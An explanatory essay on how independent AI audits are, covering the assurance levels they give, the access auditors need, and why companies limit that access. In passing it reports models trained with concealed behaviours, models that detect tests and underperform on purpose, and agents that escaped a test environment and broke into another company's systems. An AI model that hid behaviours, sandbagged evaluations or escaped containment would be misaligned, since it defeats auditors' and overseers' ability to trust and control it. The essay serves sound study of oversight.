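# Auditor independence in AI auditing: low, medium and high independence and the assurance each provides

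## What an AI audit is and how its independence is graded

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, by someone qualified to judge whether claims about it are true or whether it meets a standard. The audited organisation, or auditee, may be a developer, which builds AI models or systems, or a deployer, which uses them, such as an employer that screens job applicants with software. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have since promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).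 How much anyone can conclude from such audits depends partly on the auditors' skill and methods, and partly on how independent they are of the companies that hire them.

### Audit, evaluation, assessment and assurance

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, found that some discussions treat auditing, evaluation and assurance as synonyms while others distinguish them sharply. She warned that this confusion leads people to expect different things from the same exercise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, defines *verification* as confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. *Evaluation* is any measurement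 or analysis of a system's properties, or of the organisation that runs it, whether or not anyone has made a claim about them. *Assessment* covers work that involves either activity. An *audit* is a demanding kind of assessment in which a qualified party works systematically from evidence to give somebody assurance.

*Assurance* is the confidence that a reader can justifiably place in an audit's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is favorable. An auditor who shows beyond serious doubt that a hiring tool discriminates provides high assurance, while one who reports no problems after a cursory examination provides very little.

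Other papers describe narrower definitions of auditing. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes audits from assurance. It says audits examine a system's outcomes, usually after deployment and with a punitive aim, whereas assurance also covers the processes behind those outcomes, can run throughout development and can be more constructive. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) combines the two terms and requires that the auditor have formal access to the system and reach a definite result, such as a pass or a fail, on which others can act. This excludes a journalist who tests a public product from the outside. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) likewise notes that work by journalists, academics and non-profits is not conventionally counted as auditing, even though they have played a critical part in exposing the weaknesses of AI systems. But companies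 have the least control over these examiners, so a scale of independence that excluded them would lack its upper end. Bogen's scale includes them, which is a good reason to use "audit" in the broad sense.

The distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence applies across all these terms. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued in a 2026 forum post that people wrongly conflate the two. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities generates facts. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the developer Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it analysed evidence that others had assembled. Buck suspects that third parties should generate only a small share of the facts relevant to the most serious risks, and that the company should report the rest. If he is right, even a wholly independent analyst will rely largely on material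 supplied by the auditee, and the analyst's independence will not make that material independent.

AI audits serve people who cannot examine a system themselves. A business or government agency choosing an AI product can rely on one shared assessment instead of running its own tests, which helps most when it has little in-house expertise. Investors want to know whether a company's safety claims are accurate. Insurers need standardised data to price policies, and Brundage and colleagues report that some, lacking it, have excluded AI-related harms altogether. A regulator may want evidence that a system crossed a legal threshold, in a form that will withstand a challenge. Users, and people such as job applicants who never chose the system, also depend on audits, though they will probably never read them.

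These readers can easily infer more assurance than the auditor meant to give. Financial auditors call the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job auditors actually have the "expectations gap". AI auditing could develop the same gap. In September 2026 CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a badly built system of outside assessment might "do more to protect AI companies than people". It pointed to New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

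### First, second and third parties

An auditor's independence is usually described as first-, second- or third-party. In a first-party assessment, the company assesses itself. In a second-party assessment, someone under contract to the company does the work, and in a third-party assessment, the assessor has no such tie. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses these definitions, so it classifies the "big four" accountancy firms as second-party whenever they audit a developer that has hired them.

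Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks job applications. If its own data scientists test the ranking for bias, that is a first-party audit. If it pays a consultancy to repeat the test, that is a second-party audit. A third-party audit would be a university group submitting fictitious applications, without asking anyone's permission, and comparing the scores.

The vendor will very likely call the consultancy's report a third-party audit, and much published usage would support that. *Outsider Oversight* uses "second party" mainly for checks that a supplier has met the terms of a contract, for example when a public body buys an AI product and has it tested for bias. It describes third parties as "ostensibly independent" people engaged specifically to conduct the audit. It also acknowledges that a hired consultant may be a third party in some people's usage and still not count as external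 oversight, because of who pays. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own industry body, is less concerned about who pays. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) applies the term to assessors whom developers engage at the times and depths most likely to yield a useful signal. The auditors whom Brundage and colleagues propose are also third parties, although they would work on agreed terms and see a lot of confidential material. CDT now uses "third-party AI assessment" as an umbrella term for arrangements ranging from audits of particular uses to outside staff embedded in AI companies.

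Readers can learn almost nothing about an auditor's ties to the auditee from the label "third-party". Under the strict definition, any contract with the auditee makes the work second-party. Whether a contract exists can at least be checked, but the definition is crude because it groups a consultant who needs the vendor's approval for every sentence with one who may publish any finding.

### CDT's three levels

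Bogen grades an assessment's independence by how much control the organisation being assessed has over the nature of the assessment and how its results are framed. She distinguishes low, medium (also called "moderate") and high independence, and gives each level a theory of change, which explains why that kind of assessment should have an effect.

At low independence, the auditee assesses itself or directs the people who do. The argument for this arrangement is that staff know what the company is building before outsiders do, have access to technical details and candid colleagues, and can test fixes immediately. A company that uses these advantages honestly can find and manage risks early and leave documentation for later examiners. Where secrecy rules keep outsiders away from the data, as in parts of government, there may be little alternative. But these advantages give outsiders no reason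 to trust the results, and Bogen thinks such work is unlikely, on its own, to produce lasting confidence that a company meets outside expectations. Work by an outside organization can also have low independence. Bogen places METR's early work with AI developers at this level, and METR itself had said that nobody should consider that work meaningful oversight.

Medium independence means verification by a credible outsider who is "reasonably disinterested" in the result and works by agreement with the auditee. A disinterested auditor has nothing to gain or lose from the audit's conclusion, and "reasonably" allows for the fact that a paid auditor seldom meets that standard fully. Verification is supposed to motivate a company to put its processes in order, because it knows someone will check them. It is also supposed to give other people confidence that the company has made reasonable efforts,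 though this is weaker than confidence that its system is safe. A poor result can set off closer scrutiny.

An inquiry has high independence when the auditee does not constrain the examiner's questions or the wording, emphasis or overall judgement of the findings. These inquiries are often adversarial and sometimes go on without the company's knowledge. Journalists, academics, research institutes and advocacy groups do most of them. The theory is that developers have strong financial reasons to launch, so they will give risks the priority they deserve only under pressure from someone who is free to investigate what the company would rather leave unexamined and to report it publicly. Bogen adds that observers have also tended to regard reviews that come out of an adversarial legal or regulatory process as more independent, even when the reviewer has some privileged access.

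An outsider can reasonably place more confidence in an audit's result as independence rises from low to high, but the levels do not rank audits by quality. Audits at different levels serve different purposes. For example, an engineer's test a month before launch may prevent a harm that a journalist could only have documented a year later.

The levels are bands on a continuous spectrum, and independence varies within each. Large companies commonly organise risk management into three lines of defence: the team that builds a product manages its risks, a separate compliance or risk team sets the rules, and internal auditors check whether the arrangement works. They all work for the same employer, but an internal auditor whose job is to reduce business risk, even at the cost of some revenue, has different incentives from an engineer whose team wants to ship. Bogen allows that such internal units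 can reach moderate independence. Other arrangements are harder to grade because outsiders lack the relevant facts. When the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, agreed in 2024 to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, she placed the arrangement in the middle band because the parties had not disclosed the terms and the announcement suggested collaboration more than oversight. She left open that the grade might change.

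A reader can grade an audit's independence by asking who picks the systems that the auditor examines, who sets the questions, who decides what becomes public, and whether the auditor hopes for more work. Each question identifies a different way a company can influence the result without anyone lying. The vendor of the ranking software could submit its newest version and not mention the older one that most customers still run. It could commission a test for sex discrimination and leave age out of the contract. It could receive the full report and release two pages of it. Even if it did none of these things, the consultancy might soften a finding in the hope of being rehired. Bogen extends this last concern to future work with *similar* organisations, since a reputation for harshness spreads. The risk is real because many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies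 they assess, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out.

The four answers can indicate different levels of independence. For example, a consultancy may be free to publish its findings without restriction but have had no say in the question it investigated. Two audits can therefore both have medium independence and deserve quite different amounts of trust, so the level is best treated as a first approximation and corrected using the four answers.

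CDT's scheme classifies audits by scope as well as independence. Scope runs from broad to narrow across four levels: *exploratory* (an open search for harms that nobody has listed yet), *structured* (working through a set taxonomy of harms), *focused* (one harm, examined by whatever methods suit it) and *specific* (one harm, tested against a defined metric or requirement). An independent audit can be narrow, though people often assume it must be broad. In the Gender Shades study, outside researchers tested commercial systems that infer a person's gender from a photograph, and compared error rates across groups defined by gender and skin tone. They had wider concerns about facial analysis but measured only these error rates, and they credit that approach with leading three major providers to reduce the disparities substantially. A narrow audit like this can give high assurance about the question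 it tests, but none about other questions.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants had to state how much confidence a report deserves long before AI auditors did, and AI auditors have begun to adopt their terms. The main text is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial accounts. Its central concept is *engagement risk*, the risk that the practitioner expresses an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated.

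For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a greater risk, and reports only whether anything they found suggests a material misstatement. In a reasonable-assurance report on a developer's log of safety incidents, the auditor would say in effect that the log is accurate in all material respects. In a limited-assurance report, the auditor would say that they found nothing to suggest the log was materially wrong, which could be true even if they had checked very little.

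The standard guards against that abuse by requiring that limited assurance still raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?* describes limited assurance as a range from just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance, so the practitioner has to summarise the procedures so that readers can tell how much assurance the conclusion gives. Reasonable assurance takes about as much work as an audit of financial statements. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* explains that even reasonable assurance is not absolute, because engagement risk never falls to nil.

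The EU's Digital Services Act already uses accountants' terms for assurance. It requires large online platforms to undergo yearly independent audits that assess compliance with "a reasonable level of assurance", according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). Brundage and colleagues also build on these terms in their four proposed AI Assurance Levels.

The two grades of assurance that AI auditing borrows from accounting differ in how much evidence the practitioner collects, and accountants more or less take independence for granted. The IAASB wrote its standard on the premise that practitioners are already bound by a professional code of ethics that includes independence requirements, and that they belong to firms with quality controls. A practitioner who cannot obtain the promised level of assurance must qualify the conclusion or, where that would not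 be enough, disclaim it or withdraw. AI auditing has no settled equivalent of these requirements. Bogen lists professional codes and accreditation among the things that could raise auditors' independence, and a year later Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that someone set up an accreditation programme. A reader who sees "reasonable assurance" in an AI audit therefore has to find out both how much evidence supports the phrase and how free the auditor was to report it, whereas a reader of company accounts can usually start with the evidence.

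### Why access and independence pull apart

Access to evidence about an AI system and freedom to report on it usually belong to different people. Brundage and colleagues write that companies' statements about their own systems may draw on deep inside knowledge but lack the credibility of an outsider's, while outsiders who are free of conflicts of interest often lack the access they would need to judge the risk. An outsider can usually test only the public version of a product, after release, by studying its outputs. Bogen notes that a system might pass every statistical test for bias on its outputs and still rely on unacceptable stereotypes to produce them. The vendor's own engineers are better placed to discover this, but their managers decide whether anyone hears about it.

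An agreement with the company gives an auditor access, but the company can later withdraw it. A reader replying to Buck's post compared the assessor to someone whose sibling confides everything in them. If the sibling does something seriously wrong, telling the parents ends the confidences and keeping quiet makes the listener complicit, so "either way you lose something, access or integrity". Buck agreed that the tension was concerning, but said Redwood mostly avoids it because it depends little on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them. The problem is therefore most serious for organisations whose work would stop if developers no longer invited them in.

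Access and dependence tend to go together, but law can weaken the link. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must give its auditor unrestricted access to all the data the audit requires, and a court or regulator can compel disclosures that no company would volunteer. Elsewhere access remains scarce, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists it among the market's main challenges, alongside quality, skills and innovation. Bogen observes that even reviewers with legally backed access have to learn an unfamiliar system, and that some meet resistance from the company over which details they are entitled to see.

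## What each kind of access lets an auditor establish

Auditors can support claims only about things they were able to examine. Most writing on AI audits borrows its terms for access from software testing. *Black-box* access means sending a system inputs and reading its outputs. *White-box* access also covers the system's inner workings, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the values a model computes as it processes an input), and lets the auditor retrain the model. *Grey-box* access falls in between. An auditor might see the probability that a model gave to each possible next word, but not the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) added *outside-the-box* access, which covers information about how a company built and uses a system, such as its code, training data, documentation and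 internal test results.

### The ladder of access

Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether a developer's chatbot could help someone carry out a cyberattack. An auditor with the lowest level of access, such as a journalist, can use only the public product. If the journalist gets working attack code out of the chatbot, that proves the product could produce it on that day. If the chatbot refuses, the underlying model may still have the ability. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that safeguards around a released product can hide what the model can do, and that query limits may leave a tester with too few answers for sound statistics. However, outside researchers and ordinary users of public products often find behaviour that controlled tests miss, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the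 Wild* (2026) notes.

A programming interface, or API, lets the auditor's own software send thousands of queries and control settings such as the randomness of the answers. The auditor can then support a claim about frequency, such as that the system gave usable attack code in 4% of 5,000 attempts. If the developer provides this access before launch, the auditor can test the system before any customer is at risk. But a frequency does not explain why the system answers as it does, or what the developer intended. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this kind of testing to crash-testing a car without inspecting its components.

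Developers can also supply versions of a model without safeguards. A "helpful-only" model has not had the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and a developer can switch off the filters that screen requests and answers. An auditor can use these versions to estimate how much help an attacker would get if every safeguard failed. The auditor has to test separately how often customers would get past the safeguards on the released product.

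Many models write out intermediate steps, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor who can read these steps may be able to show that a model failed a task because it declined to try, not because it lacked the skill. But the auditor cannot assume that the steps give the real cause of an answer. Casper and colleagues reported that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the process that produced those decisions.

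Access to a model's internals makes some negative claims easier to support. For example, an auditor may suspect that a chatbot is sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear about politics. Reading thousands of conversations without finding a case would not rule this out. Casper and colleagues suggest instead training a simple classifier on the model's activations to distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the difference, so it is unlikely to pander in this way. This is not proof, since interpretability methods are imperfect and a better classifier might have succeeded. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, training it further on a small set of examples, to see whether an ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. Neither method shows how often a behaviour occurs among real customers.

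An auditor with access to training data can see what went into a model. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful material and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. In the chatbot's case, the auditor might find that the developer had trained it on collections of attack code. The auditor could not infer from this how the finished chatbot behaves because, as Cen and Alur explain, the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on the developer's other training choices.

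Records of those choices have the same limitation, but they can expose a questionable decision early. Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts on Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula might have asked about the weighting much sooner.

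Internal documents include test reports, incident reports, minutes and records of release decisions. An auditor can use them to show that a developer's own tests found a risk before launch, or that the developer published only its favourable results. The auditee may have altered the documents, and they do not prove that staff followed the written procedures. A company's statement about its documents is weaker evidence than the documents. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That gave METR some context, but an evaluator would need the results to check such a statement.

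Staff interviews can provide evidence that a team routinely skipped a required test, even if no document records it. They are poor evidence of what the chatbot can do, and employees can describe only what they know. Brundage and colleagues' list of access types also includes casual conversations, as well as sitting in on meetings and following a piece of work from start to finish, which let the auditor observe a practice instead of hearing about it.

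The highest level of access covers models that the developer uses internally and has not released. Brundage and colleagues give the examples of research models, preview versions for partners, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. They call it "portfolio blindness" to audit the most visible or best-behaved system and treat it as representative of the company. An auditor who can examine the internal models can support a claim about the controls on each of them. Ruling out an undisclosed model is much harder and would require at least a full account of how the developer used its computing power.

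An auditor can have a high level of access and still lack a lower one. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They could not query the main model involved, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Time also limits what an auditor can find, and Charnock and colleagues treat it as a separate component of access, alongside access to the model and to information about it. External evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

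### The dispute over black-box audits

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. As far as was publicly known, outside auditors of the most advanced models had worked mainly with that kind of access. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of a system's possible inputs, and has to guess which ones matter. Such tests had proved unreliable at detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. An auditor who finds one bad output has proved that a failure exists, but can't rule out failures from any finite number of good outputs without making assumptions about the untested inputs.

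White-box access gives the auditor more ways to search, though it does not remove this difficulty. The auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model furthest towards a bad output, or can alter the model's activations directly. Researchers first developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 as white-box attacks on openly available models, then tried them on the closed ones.

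Bogen took her example of stereotypes that output tests can miss from this paper. Imagine that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply through the vendor's ranking software, half of each group for warehouse jobs and half for care jobs. The software favours men for the warehouse and women for care work:

| | Men passed | Women passed |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Care jobs | 200 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
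| All jobs | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |

A test that compares overall pass rates finds no difference between men and women, although the software applies a stereotype to every applicant. An auditor who thought to compare pass rates separately for the two kinds of job would catch it from the outputs alone. But the stereotype might depend on hobbies, career breaks or some combination that the auditor never considers. With access to the internals, the auditor could remove the software's internal representation of sex and see whether the scores change, a technique that Tlaie and Farrell (2025) call concept erasure in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. A vendor that knew about the output test in advance could also adjust the software to pass it without changing the underlying reasoning.

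Later in 2024, Cen and Alur argued that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, though it is not always enough. Testing the finished system gives evidence about that system, whereas the same training data or code could have produced many different ones. The same test also works on systems with different designs, so auditors can standardise it, and the company does not have to reveal trade secrets. These are good reasons to insist on black-box access first. Their claim that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice is too strong, because it assumes that the company passes on the system's real answers and that the system behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

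Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the value of deeper access in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, and to avoid confessing it. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses at the behaviour. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best result, 58.0%, came from a black-box tool that used a second model to write many varied opening texts for the target model to continue. White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. On the group of models where they helped most, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One white-box tool, which tried to steer models towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

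This weakens any assumption that an auditor with more access will find more. It is weaker support for testing through a public product, because the successful tools fed the models raw text or the beginning of an answer, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. Some tools also turned up relevant evidence that the agent ignored, mistook for noise or failed to turn into a correct guess, so a more skilled investigator might have got more from the same internals.

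The newest results suggest that the value of access depends on what the auditor is measuring. Goyal and colleagues varied how much of a model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power the auditor could use to analyse the answers. In their first experiment, the auditor estimated the gap between a system's average predictions for two groups of people. Seeing the internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had enough computing power to use them. This makes sense because the gap can be estimated from outputs alone. An auditor of the ranking software would therefore need many queries to measure the difference in pass rates, and might need the internals to find out whether a stereotype caused it.

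In the second experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the system's answer to an input with its answer to a similar one. An auditor who saw only the final answers did no better than guessing at detecting these swaps, no matter how many queries they made or how much computing power they used. An auditor who could see the raw score behind each answer did better, and one with access to the layers inside the model did better still. The systems in these two experiments were small and artificial, and other detection methods might do better, so the exact figures may not carry over to commercial products.

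The third experiment tested whether a detector could tell lies from honest replies in four large language models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on 100 replies with access to one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by one trained on 3,000 replies without access to internals. Further layers added very little. But when Goyal and colleagues tested detectors with full access on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More training data often lowered scores on these unfamiliar lies, and for some kinds of lie so did more access, probably because the detectors had become too specialised.

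Casper and colleagues were right that access to a model's outputs alone cannot support strong claims that a problem is absent, and the later work shows that access to its internals does not automatically support such claims either. An auditor should therefore ask for the access that a particular claim requires, and report both the claim and the access.

### What 1,000 clean answers prove

An auditor can still use black-box tests to put an upper limit on how often a system fails. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 queries at random from those that customers send, and the system handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of 1,000 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the system handles all of n queries correctly, the limit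 is roughly 3/n.

The 95% means that a system that failed on 0.3% of queries or more would pass this test at most one time in twenty. Even 0.3% may be a lot, since a chatbot that answers a million queries a day could fail 3,000 times daily without contradicting the result. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the auditor would need three million answers without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) concludes that existing test suites are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

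Better tests can make up for some of this shortfall. Kaur gives an invented example of an attack that works nine times in ten on a risky system and one time in ten on an acceptable one. A single failed attack then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers from a standard test for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 queries. The evidence comes from the difference between the two success rates, so an attack that works equally well on both systems provides none. This is a strong argument for deeper access, because an auditor who can fine-tune a model or remove its safeguards may be able to build attacks with a larger difference.

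The 0.3% limit also depends on three conditions that an auditor with black-box access may not be able to check. The first is that the queries are a random sample of real use. Suppose the system fails on 10% of requests in Spanish but on no others, and Spanish requests make up 5% of its traffic. Its overall failure rate is then 0.5%. A random sample of 1,000 queries would contain about five failures on average, and the chance of it containing none is less than 1%. But if the company picks 1,000 queries and includes none in Spanish, the auditor will see no failures and report a rate below 0.3%. The company may not have meant to deceive anyone, and may simply have used the examples it had to hand. Near-copies of the same query cause a similar problem, because they don't count as separate trials.

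The second condition is that the auditor tested the version people use. The system can behave differently once a company changes the model's standing instructions, relaxes a filter, connects the model to a search engine or sends some customers' requests to another model. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". The model itself may also change, since developers often keep working on it while outsiders test it in the weeks before release. If the auditor tested version A and customers have version B, the 1,000 clean answers place no limit on B's failure rate without separate evidence that the two behave alike. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models, monitor later changes, and let a conclusion lapse when its assumptions stop being true. An outsider without the company's cooperation can record the date and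 repeat the test, but Bogen warns that such outsiders may not realise an important update has taken place.

The third condition is that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use. It may not, because a developer may have tuned it to do well on familiar tests or because the system may detect that it is being tested. If it always behaves well in tests, it is certain to give 1,000 clean answers whatever its failure rate in use, and asking a million questions would tell the auditor nothing more. Kaur cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, so auditors cannot dismiss this possibility.

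These conditions matter much less when an auditor finds a failure. A journalist with a reproducible example of attack code has shown that the system can produce it, even if the sample was unrepresentative. Independent outsiders with little access can therefore prove that a problem exists much more easily than they can prove that it does not.

### Why neither can replace the other

Access and independence are separate properties, though few auditors have much of both. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines access by the material an investigator can obtain, not by the investigator's institutional role, because the same party may have different access in different incidents. A government regulator called in after an accident may start with only the system's outputs, while a business that rents the model from its developer can see more.

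Goyal and colleagues describe an "exchange rate" between access, data and computing power, because in some audits more of one makes up for less of another. Independence is not interchangeable with any of them. In their experiment with replaced answers, an auditor with no ties to the developer would still have been guessing if they saw only the final answers. An engineer at the developer could look up the real answers, but however much access the engineer had, readers could not tell whether the engineer had chosen convenient queries or a manager had removed an awkward result.

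## Why independent auditors struggle to get access

Companies decide what most outside auditors may see. They withhold some things for legitimate reasons and others for self-serving ones, and an auditor often cannot tell which explains a particular refusal. Either way, the auditor cannot draw a conclusion that the missing evidence might have supported.

### What companies are protecting

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report, which presents the companies' case for limiting access, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting intellectual property such as training data and model weights. It also recommends that assessors show they can keep information secure before they receive it. A detailed description of a safeguard could help someone defeat it, and a developer may be unable to let outsiders repeat internal tests that rely on secret techniques or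 on infrastructure it cannot share securely. These concerns are reasonable, but a company that decides which information is "necessary" can partly determine what its auditor finds.

Trade secrets can weaken an audit even when the auditor sees them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR freely states its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points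 where another expert might have disagreed.

Redaction does not always limit an audit this much. Earlier in the year, METR studied the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since a developer's methods for speeding up its own research are among the secrets its competitors most want to learn.

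Theft is a more serious danger than leaks to competitors. A model's weights are a set of files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. An auditor who works remotely usually needs credentials that travel over the internet. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that attackers who stole these credentials might be able to extract the weights, remove safety controls or insert a backdoor. Deeper access increases the risk. In 2026 attackers stole a key that the auditor METR used to query public models, and they later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

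This is a good argument for controlling where an auditor works, but a weaker one for refusing deep access altogether. An auditor can study a model's activations or retrain it without taking away a copy, because the developer can run the auditor's experiments on its own machines. If the developer allows only ordinary queries, the auditor will find it much harder to rule problems out.

A company also may not have the right to share personal data. Chatbot conversations contain medical questions and family quarrels, and a hiring system's records contain people's employment histories. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law limits access to some datasets. A company can remove identifying details such as names, but it may also remove information the auditor needs. If the vendor of the ranking software deletes applicants' sex and age, the auditor can no longer measure whether the software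 treats men and women differently. If the vendor supplies a small "cleaned" sample, the auditor has to trust that it resembles the full set.

When an audit involves hazardous or classified information, the developer may be the one who lacks access. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that outside assessors are especially useful in classified fields, where developers may not have the necessary data or expertise. A government laboratory, for example, might know which step in building a weapon is hardest and test whether a model can help with it. But it could not publish the questions, and perhaps not even the score, without helping people who want to build the weapon. Other scientists could not check the test, so outsiders would have to rely on the laboratory's reputation. Export controls can also prevent foreign nationals from seeing some information, which limits who can join the audit.

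Companies also worry about what auditors will find. An auditor might learn that a monitoring system the company had publicly praised had failed, and a court might then order the company to hand over the auditor's report. A US federal court ordered Capital One, a bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies will largely have to bear this risk, since an audit that could not expose wrongdoing would provide no assurance. They add that while audits are voluntary, a company that agrees to one takes on a legal risk that its less scrupulous competitors avoid.

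### Too little time, too few people

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The Frontier Model Forum says results are most useful when they come from a version close to the one customers will use, because an early version may have quirks that disappear. This reason for testing late holds if the auditor wants to make a claim about the product.

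An auditor who arrives in the last week before launch can learn something about the finished model but almost nothing about risks that arose in the months before. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model could cause serious harm while its developer is using it internally, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Apollo, a company that tests models for scheming, was by then preparing to place its own staff inside AI developers, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the Hugging Face break-in supports the conclusion, because it arose during development and no test of a final version could have caught it.

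Developers keep updating a model after it is finished. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so an auditor who spends four months on a thorough study may end up describing a version that nobody uses any more. Aviation and information security have rules for re-examining a product or organisation after a significant change, but AI developers update their systems far more often, and experts have not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

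More staff would help, but few people combine skill at testing AI models with deep knowledge of a field such as biological weapons. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that it cannot audit a role it lacks. He also told Krywko, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), that auditors mainly need access to people. In his view, auditors given a million documents can get no more done than auditors given none.

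The Hugging Face break-in produced more evidence than the small team investigating it at OpenAI could read, so the team had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. A longer visit might have given them time to read the evidence themselves, but it would not have given them direct access to that data.

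Money limits some auditors more than others. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that the least demanding audit they propose would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that one lasting many months and relying mainly on direct evidence might cost $1 million or more. These sums are small for a leading developer but large for a university group. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so at least one non-profit can afford such work. But the Frontier Model Forum lists sustainable funding among the field's unsolved problems.

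Computing power can cost more than salaries. An auditor needs three million answers without a failure to support an upper limit of one failure in a million. Those answers would cost $30,000 at one cent each, or $30 million if each trial is a long task that an AI agent carries out for $10. An auditor with a fixed budget has to accept a weaker limit or persuade the developer to supply the computing power, which makes the auditor dependent on the developer.

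### Testing without permission

Journalists and academics can avoid negotiating with a company by testing its public product, but they may then break its terms of service, which often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. Auditors have to make such attempts to find out whether the safeguards work. The company can suspend a tester's account and might sue, and the tester might also fear prosecution. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalises unauthorised access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts circumventing technical measures that protect copyrighted works, including software. Lawyers can dispute whether a prompt written to get around safeguards breaks either law, and a researcher without a legal department may not want to risk a court case over it.

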